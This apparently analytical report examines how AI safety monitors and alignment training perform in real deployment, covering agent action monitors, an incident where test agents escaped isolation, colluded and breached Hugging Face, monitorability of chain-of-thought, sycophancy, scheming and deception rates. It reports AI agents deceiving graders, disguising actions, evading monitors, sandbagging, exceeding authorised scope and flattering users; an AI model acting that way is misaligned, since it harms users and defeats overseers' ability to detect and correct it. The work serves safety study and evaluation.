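AI reviewers can also change how carefully people read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

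The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
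| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| AI review | 19 | 260 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. OpenAI warns that teams may treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety. These figures are consistent with that, though reviewers with twice as much work might have read less carefully anyway. The company studied was also unusual in having no limits on spending for AI tools.

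Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written pull requests in popular repositories, although some maintainers may have read them without recording it. In projects for AI research and development, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

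He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. But these measures miss many defects and cover only short periods. A bug that both the AI and human reviewers missed would appear in them only after someone noticed and fixed it.

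## How much do monitors of AI agents catch in real operation?

A code reviewer can read a program before anyone uses it, but an AI agent also runs commands, changes files and contacts other computers while it works, and any of these actions can do immediate damage. A monitor can examine each action before it runs and block the bad ones, or it can read the record of the session afterwards and raise an alarm.

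A monitor that approves actions in advance can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for approval, and false alarms delay legitimate work. A monitor that reviews the record afterward can check the whole session and detect steps that look suspicious only in combination. Because it can't undo those steps, its value depends on how quickly someone responds.

For either kind, the share of bad actions that lead to a response is

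share acted on = coverage × recall × response

Coverage is the share of bad actions that the monitor sees, and recall is the share of those that it flags. Response is the share of correct alarms that lead a person or program to intervene. If a monitor sees 80% of bad actions, has 90% recall, and half of its correct alarms lead to an intervention, only 36% of bad actions are acted on. When companies publish one of these figures, it is usually recall.

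### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask the user before doing anything else, such as using the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people get tired of these requests. Some turn the restrictions off, and others write permission rules that are far too broad or approve commands they don't understand. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a second model decide whether to approve each request in the user's place.

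In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The user was therefore interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

Before using Auto-review internally, OpenAI tested it on recorded requests from March that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The approval rate in the snapshot was 99.0%, so delivered performance matched announced performance on this measure. However, OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios vary with the setup.

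OpenAI tested how well Auto-review blocks dangerous actions on synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few such actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent does more than the user wanted, such as weakening a security setting or deleting something irreplaceable. It also denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from three serious kinds of prompt injection. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, but OpenAI considers most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

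Usability was therefore measured on real traffic and safety on invented cases, so the two results can't be combined into a precision figure. The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes or how many of the seven denials were justified. Bad requests are so rare that most of the denials could be false alarms. The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it treats the users' decisions as correct. If some users approved dangerous requests without reading them, Auto-review was right to disagree with them in some cases.

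Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Their red teams found cases in which it approved commands it should have denied. It also does not review actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of those in the snapshot. They did not design it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a miss rate on real cases for a similar monitor. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that lets low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing code inside the project, run unchecked. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines the rest. It starts with a quick yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it before making the final decision.

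Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted that trade because the filter alone would block about one harmless action in twelve.

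A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the quick filter and to choose what information the classifier would see, which tends to lower the miss rate on them. The miss rate in daily use may therefore be higher than 17%.

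In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a code change is not permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Auto-review had 90.3% recall on overeager actions and auto mode had 83%, but these results do not show that Auto-review is better, because its cases were synthetic. Auto mode's own recall was higher on synthetic cases, at 94.3%. But those cases were attempts to leak data, so the difference could come from the type of problem as much as from the use of synthetic cases.

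A monitor that misses 17% of overeager actions could still be better than the person it replaces. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said users were accepting 93% of permission requests. It described the mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

Later evidence suggests that few people keep up careful review. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). It supported the decision with a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw a dangerous command presented as a routine request. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The human rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Paid testers have less to lose than engineers working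 on their own systems, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the difference is very large.

Auto mode does much worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode had a miss rate of 81%.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. The model has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought and actions. It rates the severity of any problem and sends suspicious cases to people.

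By March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real session had reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming against the company.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. For 30 million sessions, 0.1% would be 30,000, thirty times the number of moderate alerts. Unusual setups may also have a different rate of problems from standard ones.

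These figures do not include recall, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. Its closest substitute is to compare the monitor's flags with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every session that employees reported through other channels, and some that nobody had reported.

This comparison would be a good way to estimate recall if employees and the monitor found problems independently. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch has marks. The method fails if some fish are easier to catch than others, and some misbehaviour is much easier to notice. For example, both employees and the monitor will probably notice an agent that deletes a colleague's files.

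Suppose there are 1,000 bad sessions, 100 obvious and 900 subtle. Employees report 20 of the obvious ones. The monitor flags all 100 obvious sessions and 90 of the subtle ones. It has caught every session that employees reported, but its recall is 19%, since it flagged 190 of the 1,000 bad sessions.

Even if the two sources were independent, matches in ten out of ten reports would be compatible with a recall as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. A better test would plant subtle problems in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the task was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

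| Monitor | Recall on synthetic or staged cases | Results on real traffic | Recall on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | 90.3% on overeager actions | 99.0% of 720 requests approved | Not reported |
| Claude Code auto mode | 94.3% on attempts to leak data | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | 83% of 52 known cases |
| OpenAI's internal coding monitor | 100% on a sabotage test | About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions | Not measured; all employee-reported cases flagged |

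### The Hugging Face incident

The "less than 0.1%" figure applied to internal coding, but the most serious incident of summer 2026 began elsewhere at OpenAI. In July the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents escaped this isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

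METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's accounts differ on what its monitors covered before the incident. Its technical report of 26 August says that chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had also listed frontier reinforcement learning runs as a focus, but acknowledged that monitoring did not cover every run that used tools. The technical report also says that the company's current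 monitor would have caught the early activity if it had been running, which implies that no equivalent monitor covered the July tests.

Ordinary security tools were running, and they did raise alarms. The main events in OpenAI's report are:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no halt |
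| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to the tests and advised that they need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared service failed led staff to a serious compromise | Staff took the service offline and fixed known faults; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
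| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

The July tests had no chain-of-thought monitor, which was a failure of coverage. On 27 June the failure was in the response, because a tool detected the activity and people correctly identified its source but let the tests continue. A monitor with perfect recall would not have helped if people had responded to its alert in the same way. On 5 July staff did intervene, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered.

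The period before July is harder to classify. OpenAI later reviewed chains of thought from a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. OpenAI's accounts don't make clear whether a monitor was reading that run. If not, this was another gap in coverage. Otherwise, either the monitor failed to detect a growing problem or nobody acted on its alerts.

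The incident is therefore little evidence of the recall of Auto-review or the March coding monitor, since neither monitored these agents. It does show that a reader could easily misunderstand a coverage figure of more than 99.9% without knowing which traffic it refers to.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all internal use of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with tools. Simple classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. This takes substantial computing power.

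OpenAI also changed how staff should respond to problems its monitors find. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding one. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, before the change, staff had let the tests continue after identifying where the activity came from.

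An hour's delay would probably have left time to respond before the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR found that over 50 agents had joined the main communication channel within a few hours of its first message, but the attack began more than two days later. A faster attack could do its damage before anyone finished reading the alert. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when staff do not respond.

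OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent record tested.

The chain-of-thought claim is plausible, because OpenAI found that the agents' reasoning was very explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders. But OpenAI ran these tests on a known incident, and it says hindsight helped it improve recall for this kind of behaviour. It gives no false-positive rate for the tests, so it isn't clear how many other alerts staff would have had to handle. An earlier alert would also have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it.

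METR's investigation can't confirm the claims. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 agent records, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope of their work. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the material, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR found that in roughly 7% of the records, agents had succeeded in disguising some of their actions, though always on a small scale. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if the logs were intact but misleading. In that case, a monitor that reads records afterwards would need evidence from outside the agent's own record, such as network logs.

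### How readable is GPT-6 Astra's reasoning?

Monitoring more of a model's use is less helpful if the records become harder to interpret. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing Astra with monitoring of all external use that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists a decline in "monitorability" among the most important facts about the launch. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out from the available evidence what a model did or what influenced it.

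OpenAI measured this by having Astra perform tasks and asking a second model, the monitor, questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated or let a hint influence its answer. The score combines the share of cases with such behavior that the monitor identifies and the share of cases without it that the monitor clears.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol for monitors that see different evidence:

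| Evidence available to the monitor | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the difference shrinks for longer reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

The bottom row matters most for production, because OpenAI's production monitor has access to everything. Most of the decline in chain-of-thought scores comes from shorter, sometimes almost absent, reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Longer reasoning recovers much of the loss, but in a few tests Astra still gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

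Astra's higher scores for actions only partly reflect an improvement. In two tests, its final answers were more open than Sol's about what had influenced them. In another, where both models had instructions to leak confidential data secretly, Astra scored better because it hid the leak less well. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

OpenAI also measured "controllability", the ability to follow instructions about how to write the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this could also leave out evidence of misbehaviour. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments) long, the success rates were:

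| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures measure an ability, not how often Astra uses it to mislead anyone. But when OpenAI told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it had information about the monitor, which Sol did not do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require a lot of written reasoning should remain easier to monitor.

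OpenAI doesn't know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the chain of thought to any significant extent, but controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. If the trend continues in later models, the company expects to become much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. Anthropic's auto mode is less exposed to this problem because its classifier judges only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without reading the agent's reasoning.

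Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether a new model behaves better. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and Sol, and a monitor judged the results by reading the models' chains of thought. It raised 34 flags at the second-highest severity level or above for Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 for Sol. Two equally well-behaved models would produce the same gap if the monitor's recall for Astra were slightly less than half its recall for Sol.

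That is probably not the whole explanation, since Astra also did better in a test that depended on its actions. OpenAI exposed both models to messages urging them, for example, to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed that test to provoke the behaviour, so it can't show how much of the 53% drop in ordinary coding is real. To find out, OpenAI could have people examine a sample of the unflagged tasks from each model, using evidence other than the chain of thought.

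## Does trained-in behaviour hold up once people use the model?

Monitoring limits the damage when a model misbehaves, but developers would rather train the model not to misbehave. OpenAI describes alignment as its main way of preventing harmful behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Developers usually judge this training by pre-release tests, but in April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed a fault that became obvious within days of launch.

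### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before that post, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

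The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a flattering reply 2 points below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. Training favours candour as long as the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the total weight. Several changes that would each leave the weight below 40% on their own could together raise it above 40%, and training would then favour flattery.

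Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts and had experts try the model by hand. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The offline results generally looked good and the trial users liked the model, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Although some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI released it on the basis of the favourable offline and A/B results.

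The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. A flattering reply therefore scored well in both training and the trial. More participants would have made the result more precise without removing this bias. A thumbs-up also rates a single reply, while the harm from constant agreement may take weeks to appear. In its shorter account, OpenAI similarly said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

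The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

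For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI trained directly against the fault. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real ones, and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the main non-reasoning model from both offline tests and real traffic:

| Measurement | Change from the latest GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score | 0.145 to 0.052, a fall of 64% |
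| Real traffic, free users | Fall of 69% |
| Real traffic, paid users | Fall of 75% |

Here the delivered performance was slightly better than announced. The training conversations resembled real use, which probably helped. But the live figures were preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say how common sycophancy was to begin with. The model could also have learned to use any subtle kind of flattery that the grader overlooks, and neither measurement would show it.

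### Training a model not to scheme

Some misbehaviour is harder to measure because the model has a reason to hide it. OpenAI uses "scheming" to mean that an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to train versions of its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini not to scheme. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports the results.

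If developers punish a model whenever they catch it scheming, it may learn to scheme more carefully. The researchers instead used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to read written principles and reason about them before it acts. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to treat an action as forbidden when it isn't sure the action is allowed. If it can't comply, it should refuse and explain the problem to a person.

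The researchers measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Their 26 evaluations contained more than 180 environments, built by different people than the training tasks were. OpenAI also tested the training with an internal set of chats representative of production data, using prompts that might lead a model to deceive, for example by falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code.

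| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The chat test used a different method, so OpenAI cautions against comparing its reduction directly with the others. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, which increased after the training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited the models' chains of thought to remove the idea that the situation was a test, and rarer when they inserted it.

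Awareness probably can't explain all of o3's improvement. For that, the model would have had to start recognising, and behaving well in, about 97% of the cases where it used to act covertly. OpenAI suggests only that awareness explains some of the improvement. But ordinary capabilities training also increased awareness, so the same test is likely to become less informative for later models.

The chats resembled production data, but these figures come from models trained for the study. OpenAI has not reported the effect of the same training in a released product, so none of the figures measures delivered performance.

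### Deception in released models

OpenAI does have production figures for a related technique. While training the reasoning version of GPT-5, it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. Some tasks involved broken tools, and others referred to missing images. OpenAI then tested the model on similar problems and used a chain-of-thought monitor to look for deception in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic.

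It repeated these measurements for two later models in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table gives the share of deceptive responses.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54%, or 89% with strict format rules |
| Production conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

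The first two columns come from the earlier publication, and the tests or monitors may have changed since then. Still, from o3 to GPT-5, deception fell by 64–90% in the three tests, which closely matched the training tasks, and by 56% in production conversations. This resembles the anti-scheming result.

Deception in production traffic fell by almost four fifths from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but results got worse on two of the tests. OpenAI found that some of the prompts about missing images also required a strict format, such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the format and make up an answer. In some of the coding tests, the request didn't match the code the model had been given, so it tried to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this behaviour arguably benign.

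Both sets of figures can be right because such cases are rare in ordinary use. If one conversation in 10,000 had a missing image and a strict format, a rise in deception from 34% to 89% in those conversations would add about 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. A company that tracked only the overall rate would miss the fault, though it could matter a great deal to a business that sends the model thousands of scanned forms.

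GPT-5.1's rate of 7.7%, more than three times the rate reported for GPT-5 a few months earlier, also suggests that a delivered improvement can disappear in an update. Each new version is trained further for many purposes, and one of them can take priority over honesty, as instruction-following did in the missing-image tests.

The production rates depend on the monitor's accuracy. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the GPT-5 monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. OpenAI doesn't state how common deception was in that set, so precision may be different in production traffic. In April 2026 OpenAI added that GPT-5.2's chain of thought was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5's. A slight drop in the monitor's recall could explain the small difference between 2.1% and 1.6%, but recall would have had to drop by about four fifths to explain the fall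 from 7.7% to 1.6%.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release. Averaged over 24 environments, o3 acted covertly 5.12% of the time and GPT-5 2.46%, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 acted covertly 28.36% of the time, so the safety training appears to have had a large effect.

However, the rates depend heavily on the set-up. In one environment, an honest report to an auditor could lead regulators to close the organisation the model worked for. GPT-5 falsified the report in about 3% of runs, but in 21% when told that only its goal mattered. The rates also depend on definitions. When Apollo adopted a stricter definition of a covert action in one environment, the rate there dropped from 57% to 2.1%. In an equally weighted average of 24 environments, a change of that size lowers the overall rate by 2.3 points, nearly as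 much as GPT-5's entire remaining rate.

In 14% of samples, GPT-5's reasoning showed that it recognised a test of its alignment. Within most individual environments, Apollo found no significant relationship between this awareness and covert actions. It had initially reported that covert actions were rarer in samples where GPT-5 recognised the test, and took this as a sign that the awareness caused the good behaviour, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that the pattern came from differences between environments. Apollo still can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in use, since the model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

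### Long and sensitive conversations

Many tests consist of a single request, but people in distress may talk to ChatGPT for hours. A long conversation gives the model more chances to fail, even if its safeguards don't weaken. If one reply in 500 is harmful, a conversation with five replies has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 200 has about a 33% chance. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, which would raise the second figure.

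On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The share that still fall short depends on the starting rate, so if 10% of replies in such conversations fell short before, 2–3.5% still would.

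OpenAI built its offline benchmarks from difficult production conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The scores below, from the GPT-5.2 publication, are the shares of replies that did not break OpenAI's content rules.

| Topic | Instant version, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Thinking version, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
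| Mental health | 88.3% to 99.5% | 68.4% to 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 94.5% to 93.8% | 78.5% to 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.5% to 93.8% | 93.7% to 96.3% |

When developers choose test cases because older models failed on them, a new model can score higher partly by making different mistakes. The rise from 68.4% to 91.5% therefore doesn't measure how much real conversations improved. GPT-5.1's score of 68.4% also doesn't mean that it gave unsafe replies to almost a third of the people who mentioned their mental health.

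OpenAI has since made its tests more like long conversations. The tests for GPT-6 Astra included exchanges that reveal the user may intend harm only when read as a whole. OpenAI also used automated attackers that change their approach after each answer, and counted a defence as successful only if it withstood every attempt allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on both, but these too are pre-release results on deliberately hard cases.

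### Why safety may not carry over to new tasks

Agents face a further difficulty because users give them tasks their training never covered. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks than the ability to complete them. Two nearly identical tasks can require different safe actions. For example, an agent that ignores safety can create a customer's account the same way whether or not the email address is valid, but a safe agent should stop and warn the user if the address is invalid.

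They express this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the correct behaviour for a given change in the task. The larger it is, the less a few training tasks reveal about the rest. Their proof covers simple control systems that follow the rule

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

where A, B and D are matrices. The task specifies which states are costly, and another matrix, R, sets the cost of actions. The unsafe controller is the best one when the designer ignores worst-case disturbances, and the safe controller is the best one against them. Under certain technical conditions, the Lipschitz constant for the safe controller is at least c times the constant for the unsafe one, with

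c = α³ ÷ (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

Double bars denote a matrix's size, and α, which is at most 1, describes how well the matrices line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, then c is 1 ÷ (6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ at 0.05, safe behaviour varies at least 3.3 times as sharply between tasks. With ‖A‖ at 0.2, c is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe controller's behaviour consistently varied more sharply between tasks, even where the theorem didn't guarantee it.

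Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. One experiment used a simulated drone. In another, set in customer-management software, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2, which had safety rules in its instructions only when it was the safe teacher. The table shows how far each agent's behaviour was from its teacher's.

| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
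|---|---|---|
| Drone, unsafe teacher | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Drone, teacher that avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Drone, teacher that handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model, unsafe teacher | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model's imitation error was 7% higher on new tasks than on training tasks when it learned from the unsafe teacher, and 57% higher when it learned from the safe one. A developer who tested only the training tasks would have seen almost no difference between the two cases. But the model was tiny by current standards, and imitation error doesn't measure how often a model takes harmful actions.

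The experiments also cover only learning by imitation. The anti-scheming training, by contrast, gave models principles to apply to each new situation, and it greatly reduced covert actions in environments that differed from the training tasks. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading, although evaluation awareness makes its strength hard to judge.

### Do larger models plan more safely?

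*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, April 2026) tested 23 models on robot planning and found that they got better at working out what safety requires only slowly as they became more capable. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task, but a safe plan puts it in a closed drawer. The models had to infer the danger from the description, and a program checked each plan against fixed rules.

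The researchers compared three rates on 1,044 hard tasks. Feasibility is the share of plans that achieve the goal, and safety is the share that achieve it without danger. Safety intention is the share that avoid danger, whether or not the plan would work. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the rates by these amounts:

| Rate | Increase, in percentage points |
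|---|---|
| Feasibility | 26.8 |
| Safety | 12.0 |
| Safety intention | 4.5 |

Safety rose 0.45 times as fast as feasibility (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.55). Zhang and colleagues found that safety was very close to feasibility multiplied by safety intention. If safety intention stayed at 45%, every 100 extra workable plans would include 45 safe ones, the same ratio. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

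Larger models also produced workable but dangerous plans more often. From a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to one with 405 billion, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying feasibility by the share without safety intention gives the share of tasks with a workable but dangerous plan, which rose from about 0.3% to 25%. A small model may therefore look safe in use only because it can't complete a plan.

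Three proprietary reasoning models did much better, with safety intention between 71% and 81%. The best, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, still produced a dangerous plan for nearly one in five of the tasks it completed. The open reasoning models stayed below 57%, so reasoning alone was not enough. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show what made the difference. The study did not follow any robots in real use.

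### When internal tests stopped a release

Whether an agent stays within the limits of its task became a central concern after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI based a new test on the incident. The test gives a model a very difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to go beyond its authorised target. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Six days later, OpenAI expanded Astra's system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even if a model did not recognise that it was being tested, zero failures in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

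Astra's planned successor did worse in this respect, another case in which a good result for one model did not guarantee a good result for the next version. OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

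GPT-6.1 Astra has no figure for delivered performance because it was never released, and the same is true of any model a company withholds. Comparisons between tests and public use therefore include the sycophantic GPT-4o, which passed its tests, but not models that testing kept from release. These comparisons probably make pre-release testing look less useful than it is.

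## Do classifiers and tools that read a model's internals keep their reported accuracy?

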